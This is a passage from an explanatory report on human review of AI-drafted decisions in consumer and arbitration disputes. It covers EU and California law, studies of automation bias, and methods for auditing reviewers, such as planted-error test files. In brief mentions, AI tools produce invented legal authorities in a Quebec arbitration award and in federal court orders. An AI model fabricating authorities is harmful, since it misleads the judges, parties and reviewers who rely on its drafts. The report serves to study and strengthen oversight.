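Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is stricter but narrower. When a user complains about a decision such as removing a post or a listing, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. The large reversal figures from social media come from this complaint system. Article 20 doesn't cover ordinary refund disputes, and the directive leaves content moderation disputes to the Digital Services Act.

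### When the AI Act counts a dispute tool as high-risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses (European Union, 2024) includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. The list also covers systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution".

An operator cannot avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, because human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the label. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and the reviewer's role can help show that a task is minor enough to qualify.

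The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, give examples from courts. A program that only builds a timeline from the evidence is not on the list, and one that extracts facts from claims and groups similar cases could qualify for an exemption. A program that drafts small-claims decisions is high-risk and can't be exempted. Splitting the work between programs doesn't avoid this, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influences the decision. The AI Arbitrator's timeline might not be high-risk by itself, but as part of a system that also drafts the award, it probably would be if the association offered the service in the EU.

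The AI Act's introduction limits the listing for alternative dispute resolution to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, so a tool that only drafts non-binding proposals may not be covered. The act also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. It therefore probably would not apply to the fixed refund rule, although the directive would.

For high-risk systems, the people overseeing the software must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The organisation using the software must give them training, authority and support. These requirements are more specific than the directive's, but they set no minimum time per case.

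These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and many older guides still give that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the act, and the duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some systems already on the market get a grace period, so a dispute body should check both the law's start date and the date its software was first put into use.

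### A 400-euro refund under the EU rules

Suppose that in October 2028 a buyer in Portugal sends a 400-euro coffee machine back to an online shop in Germany. The shop's software refuses the refund because it has no record of a return before the deadline.

The directive doesn't apply to this first refusal, because the shop is not a listed dispute body. Article 22 might apply, because no person looked at the case and refusing money that the buyer claims under a contract arguably has a legal effect. If it does apply, the shop would probably answer that automation was necessary for the contract, and the buyer could then demand a human decision. The shop could also argue that Article 22 doesn't cover a sum this small, and the wording doesn't settle the point.

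The buyer first tries to resolve the matter with the shop, then complains to a listed dispute body. The body invites the shop to take part, and the shop has 20 working days to reply, or up to 30 if the case is complex. If it does not reply, the body may treat this as a refusal and close the case. The right to a human reviewer is then useless because there is no outcome to review. Traders could ignore the old EU platform in much the same way. The new directive requires them to answer, but EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* notes that the procedure remains voluntary. The buyer is better off if national law makes the shop take part or the shop has already promised to.

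Suppose the shop agrees. The body tells both sides that a language model will read their documents and draft the outcome. The model misreads the date on the postal receipt, concludes that the buyer missed the deadline, and drafts a refusal. The buyer asks for a human review. A qualified employee reads the draft and the model's summary, which repeats the wrong date, and confirms the refusal four minutes later.

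The body has arguably complied with the directive, even though the buyer would have won 400 euros if the employee had opened the receipt. If the outcome is binding, the buyer has better arguments under the other two laws. Under the data protection guidance, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and under the AI Act, the body should have trained the employee to watch for automation bias. If the outcome is only a proposal, both arguments are weaker, but the buyer can reject it and go to court. Few people would do that for 400 euros against a shop in another country.

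The Digital Services Act would matter only if the dispute extended beyond the money, for example if the buyer posted an angry review on a marketplace and the marketplace removed it. The buyer could then complain about the removal, and the marketplace could not leave that decision to software alone. The buyer would therefore have a firmer right to a human decision about the review than about the original dispute over money.

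### California's ban on delegation

California's SB 574, signed on 30 September 2026, restricts what arbitrators may do with generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content), but it doesn't give the parties a right to ask for a human decision-maker. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), contains no special start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026.

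Under the law, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record (the case file), the arbitrator must tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. If an arbitrator asks a chatbot what electricians usually charge for extra wiring, the electrician and the contractor should hear about the answer before it affects the award. A rule like this might have exposed the invented authorities in the Quebec case before the arbitrator signed the award.

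The law doesn't define "delegate". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), earlier versions also barred arbitrators from using AI to replace their independent analysis and from giving it any task that could influence a decision. Another clause made arbitrators responsible for the whole award, however they had used AI. The final text omits all three provisions, though the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still includes the one about responsibility for the award.

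### Is a signed AI draft delegation?

Read literally, the ban on delegating "any part" of the process is broad and seems to cover the AI Arbitrator, which drafts the reasons before a person signs. The association's own rules call the result a "preliminary decision". The law firm Reed Smith concluded that the January 2026 version would prevent the service from being used in California-based cases, and the sentence about delegation remains in the final law. The law makes no exception for parties who have agreed to use the software.

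But the same law regulates how arbitrators use AI-generated information, so it can't ban every use. Human arbitrators with law clerks also receive drafts, and people wouldn't usually say that the clerk decided the case. Legislators also dropped the ban on any task that "could influence" a decision, which would have covered almost any draft. That helps the association only a little, because the Assembly committee had described the extra clauses as mostly synonyms for "delegate", so legislators may have removed them as redundant.

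Discussing federal law in *The Silicon Arbiter*, Boston lawyer Evans (2026) suggests asking whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment over the substance, which is a more practical test. It counts in favor of the award if the arbitrator had the expertise and evidence to assess the software's analysis, was free to reject it and took personal responsibility. It counts against the award if the arbitrator only looked for obvious errors, lacked the time to do more, or worked for an institution that discouraged changes.

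Evans considers the AI Arbitrator permitted. That is fair if arbitrators work as the association describes, but Evans's test depends on what each arbitrator did. Signing the draft after ten minutes would look like delegation, while spending four hours with the contract and rewriting the draft would not, even though the software and the arbitrator's formal powers would be the same.

This test still leaves hard cases, since "any part" could include arithmetic. Evans cites a 2025 survey of the arbitration field in which 77 percent of respondents thought it appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to calculate damages. Calculating what the contractor owes is surely part of a decision, but if the arbitrator chooses the method and checks the figures, a court would have little reason to treat the AI differently from a spreadsheet.

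The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In its letter to the Assembly committee, it agreed with several of the bill's aims and pointed to its own standards for AI, but warned that safeguards could impede innovation. The association has a commercial interest, but its warning could still be right. An arbitrator who fears that any use of AI will endanger an award may avoid even harmless uses, and the parties will pay for the extra hours.

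The law sets no penalty for arbitrators who break the rule. A losing party would probably have to ask a court to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded their powers. Without the draft, that party would have little evidence of who did the reasoning.

### Does the ban conflict with federal law?

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and overrides state laws that interfere with them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026) argued that the Act would not override the bill because the bill gave guidelines for using AI in arbitration and did not affect whether claims could go to arbitration.

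That argument is weak, because the January version the committee was discussing already banned delegation, which is more than a guideline. The committee also noted that federal law overrides state laws that treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts, but it didn't explain why a rule aimed only at arbitrators would not be overridden. One argument for the law is that it leaves the agreement to arbitrate intact and regulates the arbitrator's conduct, as California's existing rules on disclosing conflicts of interest do.

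Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks being overridden unless the US Supreme Court rules that automation is prohibited. Existing precedent bars state policies that interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration, so much depends on how courts read "delegate". If the word covers only arbitrators who let the software decide, the law protects what most parties thought they were paying for. A federal challenge is much more likely to succeed if the word also covers a software-written first draft that both parties chose and a person then checked carefully, because the law would override the parties' agreement. California courts may prefer the narrower reading partly for that reason.

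### Awards with no human arbitrator

Some disputes are too small to justify even the AI Arbitrator's $2,500 fee, part of which pays for a person. For a $5,000 claim, the fee would be half the amount in dispute. Two businesses might therefore agree to let software decide alone. The law is unsettled on whether an American court would enforce the result as an arbitration award, and the judge in *LaPaglia v. Valve* did not rule even on the narrower question of AI assistance.

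Supporters rely mainly on consent. Imre Szalai, a law professor whose argument Evans sets out, points out that merchants promoted the 1925 act because they wanted quick commercial decisions. The Supreme Court has often described arbitration as a matter of contract, and the act doesn't define "arbitrator". Szalai thinks the act is flexible enough to respect the parties' choice if both understand that a program will decide. Dimitrios Ioannidis, another scholar Evans cites, also thinks the parties' choice should be decisive. The practical case is strong for small claims, because without cheap automation they often wouldn't be decided at all.

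Evans accepts that people can validly agree to let software settle a dispute, but denies that the result is an "award" under the act. In 1925 the word "arbitrator" meant a person, and courts can cancel awards under the act for corruption, partiality or misconduct, which Evans says only people can commit. Similarly, if two parties agreed to follow a coin toss, one might owe the other money under that contract, but a court would not confirm the toss as an arbitration award.

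Evans also relies on *Hall Street v. Mattel*, in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add their own grounds for court review to those in the act. Evans argues that if parties can't change that list, they can't redefine "arbitrator" either. This is less convincing, because the act lists the grounds for review but leaves "arbitrator" undefined, and parties have always had wide freedom to choose who decides. The point about misconduct is also open to question, because if one party secretly paid the software's maker to favor that party, most people would call it corruption, even though the program had no motive.

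The argument from the word's meaning in 1925 is harder to answer, particularly before a Supreme Court that has recently read old statutes this way. Evans also claims that AI cannot exercise real judgment, but that is a weaker basis for a legal rule than a fixed meaning, because what software can do changes every few months.

Consent also means less when one side writes the contract. Two builders who negotiate an AI clause know what they are giving up, but a consumer who ticks a box at checkout probably doesn't. Evans would leave the question to Congress, and suggests that any law allowing AI-only awards should require specific consent beyond standard terms. Such a law should also require reasons people can follow and tests for bias, and add grounds for court review that cover software failures.

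Horton agrees with Evans that the 1925 act covers only decisions by a person but, unlike Evans, concludes that each state can therefore decide whether to allow robot arbitration. On that view, California could ban AI-only awards without conflicting with federal law, but its limits on human arbitrators who use AI would still conflict with it.

Enforceability matters little to a marketplace like eBay. But where the winner needs a court's help to collect, a human signature is very valuable to the operator because, on Evans's reading, it turns a program's output into an award that courts will enforce. The operator gets most of that legal benefit even if the signer rushes, unless the losing side can prove how little the signer did.

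## Setting up and checking the human reviewer

A reviewer can satisfy most of these laws and still miss most of the software's mistakes. A reviewer can also make decisions worse by changing drafts that were right. An operator who wants to know whether human review works has to measure how often each happens.

Lawmakers worry mainly about reviewers missing mistakes, which happens partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace the bias to the software's design, the reviewer's motivation and the reviewer's organisation. The AI Act makes the software's provider responsible for helping reviewers stay aware of the bias. But the employer decides how many files a reviewer must clear each day, which probably matters more than a warning on the screen.

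Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and override the software when it is right. Suppose the carrier's record shows that the headphones arrived, the buyer has thanked the seller for them, and the software rightly refuses a refund. A reviewer who feels sorry for the buyer, or who wants to prove they don't just approve whatever the software decides, might order the refund anyway.

### The catch rate a reviewer needs

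Suppose software drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 80 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong drafts, which leaves 40. The reviewer also introduces errors into 3 percent of the 920 sound drafts, which adds about 28. The total is about 68, a modest improvement on 80.

If the reviewer catches only a quarter, 60 of the original errors remain. With the 28 new ones, the total is about 88, so the operator would have done better with no review at all. The reviewer breaks even when the errors caught equal the errors added:

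0.03 × 920 ÷ 80 ≈ 35 percent.

This threshold rises quickly as the software improves. With 40 wrong drafts instead of 80, the same reviewer would have to catch 72 percent of them. With 20 wrong drafts, even a reviewer who caught every one would add more errors than they removed, because they would spoil 3 percent of the other 980 drafts, or 29. If an operator upgrades the software but keeps the same review procedure, review that used to reduce errors can start to increase them, even if the reviewer is just as careful as before.

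The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. A reviewer who wrongly grants three 60-dollar refunds but prevents one mistaken account suspension has probably done more good than harm.

### Law students reviewing debt cases

The experiment closest to small disputes concerns default judgments in Los Angeles. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with a court that reviews as many as 30,000 requests a year from debt collectors. Its staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent, a defect such as a debt too old to sue over should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent the judgment should have been smaller.

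They then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students were randomly assigned to work alone, while others saw recommendations, with quotations from the case file, from a program built on GPT-4.1, a language model well behind those of late 2026. Students with the program were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. The table shows the results for the two most serious kinds of defect.

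| | Students alone | Students with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a defect that should block the judgment (11 reviews) | 73% | 82% |
| Accepted a request with no such defect | 82% | 91% |
| Caught an error that should reduce the amount (18 reviews) | 61% | 94% |
| Accepted a request with no such error | 93% | 91% |

The first row rests on very few files, and the difference between 73 and 82 percent is a single review. The second row has a larger sample and shows that the opposite error can be common, since students working alone wrongly rejected nearly one in five requests that had no blocking defect.

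Both groups made more errors on this point than a clerk who approved every request would have made. Students with the program were wrong in about 20 of 204 reviews and students without it in about 39, while the clerk would have been wrong in 11. But a creditor whose sound request is rejected can probably file it again, whereas a debtor may lose wages over a debt that is no longer enforceable. Students with the program stopped nine bad requests and wrongly rejected about 18 sound ones, which is worthwhile if a wrongful judgment does at least twice as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

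The students added little to the program's accuracy. On six of the seven requirements, students with the program were one to three points more accurate than the program alone, and on the seventh they were two points less accurate. These differences could be due to chance. The students caught most of the program's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations where students working alone got the answer right, which is automation bias on a small scale.

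Even the unaided students were much better than the court at stopping bad requests. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests, although the audit found blocking defects in six. The students had more time and a checklist that covered each requirement separately, which the court's standard procedure lacks. A checklist and six more minutes may therefore help such a court more than the software would. Each student took part in only one session, and a clerk in the eighth month of the same work might trust the program more or less than they did.

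### Judges and lay people with algorithmic advice

Most research on judges and algorithms comes from criminal courts, where software estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this work and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and one study found that a risk tool's influence declined over time.

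The strongest evidence cited is the first randomized trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool, followed them 70 percent of the time, but their decisions had about the same rates of both kinds of error as decisions made without the tool.

Weak advice may be part of the reason. A further analysis of the trial found that the tool's recommendations had a higher error rate than the judges working alone. A review of six pretrial tools found scores from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges who often disregard advice of that quality may have good reason to do so.

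Judges also differ in how well they override the algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm's inputs did not fully capture. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

Lay people seem no more inclined to follow software blindly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no legal expertise to grant or deny parole in cases based on real criminal records. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. Their accuracy was 60 percent alone, 59 percent with the recommendation, and 60 percent with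 both.

Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 percent of cases without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had invented the AI's advice and made it right exactly half the time. Someone who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time, so the advice did influence participants. It moved them towards right and wrong answers about equally, which is why their accuracy barely changed. The experiment can't show whether people would benefit from good advice.

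The study's main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates fell from 27 points when participants decided alone to 17 with the recommendation and 11 with the chart. But participants made more decisions in each successive condition, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased participant who is right 60 percent of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps look very much like chance, although the researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions wouldn't matter.

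Two Japanese experiments gave participants conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, participants acting as lay judges read that the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, or the reverse. According to a later reanalysis, *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, it made no significant difference which of the two had recommended prison, but mitigating circumstances did change the sentences. These participants always had a human opinion to compare with the AI's, whereas someone approving draft refunds usually has only the draft.

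### From criminal courts to small disputes

The finding that judges don't over-rely on software probably doesn't apply well to online dispute resolution. A risk tool gives the judge a score based on a few facts such as age and criminal record. A language model gives the reviewer a finished decision with reasons, which is more persuasive and takes more effort to replace. Judges are also senior and hard to fire, while a marketplace agent may have a target of several cases an hour.

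Small disputes are easier to review than bail decisions in other ways. A judge setting bail has to predict what someone will do next month, but a reviewer can often check the date on a postal receipt. If the dispute software is also more accurate than a bail risk tool, ignoring it will do more damage.

One finding does carry over, which is that a person who can override the algorithm, and often does, may still leave the error rate unchanged. The Los Angeles experiment is a better guide to the numbers because its reviewers checked documents in low-value civil cases, although it used law students rather than paid reviewers and its software didn't draft decisions.

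### Which cases reach a person

An operator can send a human reviewer every draft decision, only those a party complains about, or a selection. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* distinguishes overseers who can influence the initial decision from those who can only correct it afterwards. Correction afterwards is good enough for most refunds, but the reviewer should act before an account is suspended or a judgment lets a lender take someone's wages.

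For everything else, reviewing selected drafts usually works better than reviewing every draft. Suppose the 200 most doubtful of the 1,000 drafts contain 60 of the 80 errors. If the reviewer catches half of the errors and spoils 3 percent of the sound drafts they see, about 54 errors remain after they review only these 200, compared with 68 after they review all 1,000. If the doubtful files are harder and the reviewer spoils 10 percent of the sound ones, reviewing only the 200 still leaves fewer errors, about 64.

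When people review only selected cases, errors in the other cases go unseen. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a US food-benefits program, compared reviewing only the cases that an AI flagged with also giving ordinary review to some unflagged ones. Depending on how many errors the AI detected, reviewing only flagged cases met the target in 17 to 21 jurisdictions, while the combined method met it in 25 to 27. Under the combined method, flagged cases that a reviewer failed to correct got no second review, so these failures did more damage than errors the AI failed to flag. A dispute operator should therefore draw its random checks from all cases, including those a reviewer has just approved.

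### A first view without the draft

A reviewer who reads the draft first may never form an independent opinion. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged whether a defendant was probably guilty. Half saw a supposed AI system's assessment before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterward.

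Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's draft are less likely to repeat its mistakes, but they also lose its help when it is right. When the AI was wrong, 66 percent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen its answer. In the two cases where the AI was right, only 35 percent of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63 percent of those who had seen its answers.

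It is also unclear whether judging first improved the final answers. After participants saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it, 43 percent of those who had judged first were right, compared with 34 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants fully endorsed the AI's wrong answer. Another 67 chose "medium" guilt, although the evidence clearly pointed one way. The equivalent in a refund dispute would be a reviewer who doubts the software and awards the buyer half the refund.

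A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases confirmed the effect on first judgments. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had already seen it put the probability at 28.

Some judges already decide a case first and then have AI draft the ruling. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a federal judge in Texas who sometimes does this in familiar areas of law. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan an assistant called JudgeGPT, with or without training in its use. In about a fifth of requests, judges asked it to evaluate a decision or reason independently, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, and trained judges were more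 likely to decide for themselves and use it only to write up their reasons.

Courts with a typical share of trained judges resolved about 6 percent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But the researchers didn't measure how many of JudgeGPT's errors the judges caught.

Reviewers take longer when they decide before seeing the draft, so an operator might require this only for high-stakes cases and a random sample of the rest. The system should save the reviewer's first answer before it displays the draft. If the two differ, a second person should decide, because the Spanish results suggest that a reviewer working alone may abandon a correct view after seeing a draft that contradicts it.

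### Evidence and time

The reviewer needs the original documents, and the draft should make them easy to check. In the Los Angeles program, each recommendation linked to a highlighted passage in the file. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier research found that free-form explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice, while verifiable evidence can reduce it.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested different kinds of AI help in an experiment with 206 law students working on legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut working time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

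Highlights only show the reviewer what the software found, though, so a clause it overlooked won't be highlighted. A checklist helps with this if its questions are about the case rather than the draft, for example "Does the contract say how the parties may agree extra work?"

Reviewers also need to run checks that can reveal errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a program that wrote code. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed them. In a draft award, comparing the key date with the receipt can reveal an error that rereading for clarity might miss.

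Four minutes is very little time to review a case. The assistants who audited the Los Angeles files took 14 minutes on average, with written guidelines and no draft to correct. Reviewing 1,000 drafts at four minutes each takes 67 hours, while reviewing only the 200 most doubtful at 14 minutes each takes 47. An operator who selects cases well can therefore give reviewers more than three times as long per file and still use fewer hours overall.

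The American Arbitration Association says that arbitrators who use the AI Arbitrator receive special training in reviewing AI-generated analyses. Such training should include practice on drafts that are wrong, because reviewers who have seen only good drafts learn to expect drafts to be good.

### Reasons for approving as well as changing

Many review screens probably require reasons only when the reviewer changes something, which makes approval the quickest way to finish a file. A better form requires reviewers to name the fact that decided the case and the page of the original evidence where they found it, whether or not they change anything. Two sentences are enough, and an auditor can check them later.

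None of the experiments above tested a duty to give reasons. The argument for it comes from the Quebec court, which said that people discover they are wrong when they try to justify a conclusion. The duty is also easy to evade, because a reviewer can ask a chatbot to write the justification. A page reference at least lets someone else check the justification against the document.

Requiring reviewers to edit drafts is a weaker safeguard. In a Los Angeles pilot, about six civil judges use software called Learned Hand to summarize filings and draft rulings. They must review and edit any draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The requirement is a sensible reminder that the ruling is the judge's, but a trivial edit, such as changing a comma, would satisfy it. A judge's name on a ruling doesn't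 guarantee a thorough check either. Lawfare reports that two federal judges acknowledged that staff in their chambers had used AI in drafting orders that contained invented material.

### Who employs the reviewer

A marketplace can use its own agents as reviewers cheaply and quickly because they know its rules and can open its records. But their manager is also responsible for the backlog and the cost of refunds, so they have more to fear from changing a draft than an outside reviewer does. An outside firm that wants its contract renewed, though, may avoid finding too many errors.

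Private arbitration has a subtler version of this problem. The American Arbitration Association suggests that its AI Arbitrator could bring arbitrators more work by increasing the number of cases. Arbitrators who want this work have some reason to avoid a reputation for rewriting every draft. No evidence shows that any arbitrator has held back from rewriting drafts for this reason, but the incentive is easy to reduce.

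The operator should pay reviewers by the hour, assign files at random and set no target for how many drafts they approve or change. Someone outside the team that manages the backlog should run the audits and decide whether reviewers have enough time. When the operator's own money is at stake, as in claims under a marketplace guarantee, an outside reviewer is worth the extra cost, at least on appeal.

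### How a party asks for review

Parties know things that aren't in the file. For example, a buyer knows that the box was empty, and a borrower knows that a payment went to the previous owner of the debt. A good form for requesting review therefore lets the party explain what is wrong with the decision and attach proof. It should appear directly below the decision, be free to submit in disputes over small sums, and include one sentence explaining that a person will look at the case.

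The reviewer should be someone other than the person who approved the draft, although the new EU directive doesn't require this. The reviewer should read the original evidence and the party's objection before reading the reasons for the earlier decision. A decision that would be hard to undo should not take effect until the review is over.

Requests for review can't replace the operator's own selection of cases, because the people who most need a review, such as those who never received the notice, may not ask for one.

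### What override rates can hide

Operators can easily count how often reviewers change a draft, but this override rate is a poor measure of diligence because it does not separate right changes from wrong ones. In the example of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer who catches half the errors changes 68 drafts, 40 of them rightly and 28 wrongly, leaving 68 errors in total. Someone who changed 68 drafts at random would have the same override rate but would correct about five errors and spoil about 63 sound drafts, leaving nearly 140 errors.

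A very low rate of disagreement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping the algorithm's decisions. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time. Agudo and colleagues point out that only about 18 percent of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend, and the officials probably don't know this. They seem to be rubber-stamping its ratings. But the tool may have correctly rated most prisoners low-risk, in which case agreeing with it nearly all the time could be reasonable.

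To interpret the rate, the operator can use the same kind of random audit as for unappealed decisions, as long as it keeps the original drafts. It can then compare the auditors' answer with both the draft and the final decision, and count four outcomes: errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer left, correct drafts the reviewer kept, and correct drafts the reviewer made wrong.

### Test files with known errors

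Audits are slow when errors are rare. If 8 percent of drafts are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains only about 32 errors to judge the reviewers by. A quicker method is to plant drafts with known errors among the ordinary work. This also avoids a problem that Laux and Ruschemeier raise, that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows the right answer.

Suppose reviewers catch the error in 30 of 60 test files. Their true catch rate is probably between about 37 and 63 percent, so it is very likely above the 35 percent they need to break even. But if ten reviewers shared the files, we can infer almost nothing about any one of them. A reviewer who caught the error in three of six files could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent.

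The break-even figure also assumes that reviewers spoil 3 percent of correct drafts, which cannot be checked with the 60 files. Measuring that rate to within two percentage points requires about 280 drafts that auditors have confirmed as correct. The test needs these drafts because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The kind of errors planted in a test set matters as much as the number. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may well have the same weakness. A test set for dispute reviewers should therefore include drafts in which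 every sentence is true but a decisive fact is missing, such as the clause that accepts e-mail as a signature.

Litvak's results also suggest using a second program to point reviewers to possible errors, since different systems find somewhat different errors. But the study didn't count false alarms, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore a program that questions every draft.

Test files work best if they look like ordinary files and are rare. If half the day's drafts contained an error, reviewers would become far more alert than usual. The operator should tell reviewers in advance that tests take place, base the errors on those found in audits and appeals, and make sure no test decision reaches a real party. Reviewers should learn the result while they still remember the file.

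### Signs of nominal review

Between tests, an operator can watch for trouble using records its software already keeps. Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical review takes under a minute | The reviewer did not read the file | The case depends on one tracking record |
| Almost no change to winners or amounts | The reviewer approves everything | The drafts are nearly always right |
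| Reviewers rarely open the original documents | They trust the summary | The screen already displays the relevant page |
| Approvals come in bursts before a deadline | The reviewer is clearing a queue | The reviewer reads first and submits in batches |
| Different cases have identical reasons | The reviewer copies them | The cases are nearly identical |
| Changes fall sharply after a new target | Reviewers lack time to disagree | The software improved in the same week |

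Several signs together justify a round of test files with planted errors. If reviewers approve drafts in 40 seconds and catch 10 percent of the errors, the operator should stop telling users that a person reviews each decision, because that claim is human-washing even if it is unintentional. Reviewers who approve just as fast but catch 80 percent may have easy files and a well-designed screen.

Managers shouldn't turn these signs into targets. A reviewer who must spend at least three minutes on each file can leave it open without reading it, and one who must change 5 percent of drafts will make changes whether or not the drafts need them.

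### The case against reviewing everything

Reviewing every draft is expensive for the number of errors it avoids. At four minutes per draft and 30 dollars an hour, reviewing all 1,000 drafts costs 2,000 dollars. The reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces the total by about 12, so each error avoided costs roughly 160 dollars, while the headphones in dispute cost 60 dollars. At the same catch rate, spending 14 minutes on each of the 200 most doubtful drafts costs 1,400 dollars and avoids about 26 errors, or 54 dollars per error.

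Whether a full check is worthwhile depends on how often drafts are wrong and how much harm a missed error does. For financial briefs, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counts a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so checking every line is worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts are wrong. The AI reviewer in the study tended to check everything or nothing, and when it knew the true error rate, it switched between the two close to that threshold. Human reviewers may behave less predictably, but they also need an accurate error rate to decide how carefully to check.

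Human review also delays people who were going to win anyway. If each correct refund is held for three days awaiting approval, 1,000 buyers wait so that a reviewer can fix a few dozen decisions. Someone living from pay cheque to pay cheque may prefer a quick decision with an easy appeal.

The most serious objection is that some reviewers are less accurate than the software. *Putting a human in the loop* found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendation when they could adjust it, but their adjustments made the results less accurate. They also felt more confident in the predictions they submitted. An operator could easily end up with happier staff and users but worse decisions.

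Supporters of universal review are right about new systems, which can fail in ways that nobody predicted and that a selection based on known kinds of error will miss. When an operator first introduces the software or replaces the underlying model, it doesn't yet know which drafts are doubtful. It can have people review every draft for the first few weeks, compare the results with audits, and then withdraw reviewers from the types of dispute where they make more errors than they fix. Where the law requires a person in every decision, the operator can't withdraw them, but it can give them more time for difficult files and stop them from changing routine drafts unless they can point to a document that contradicts the result.
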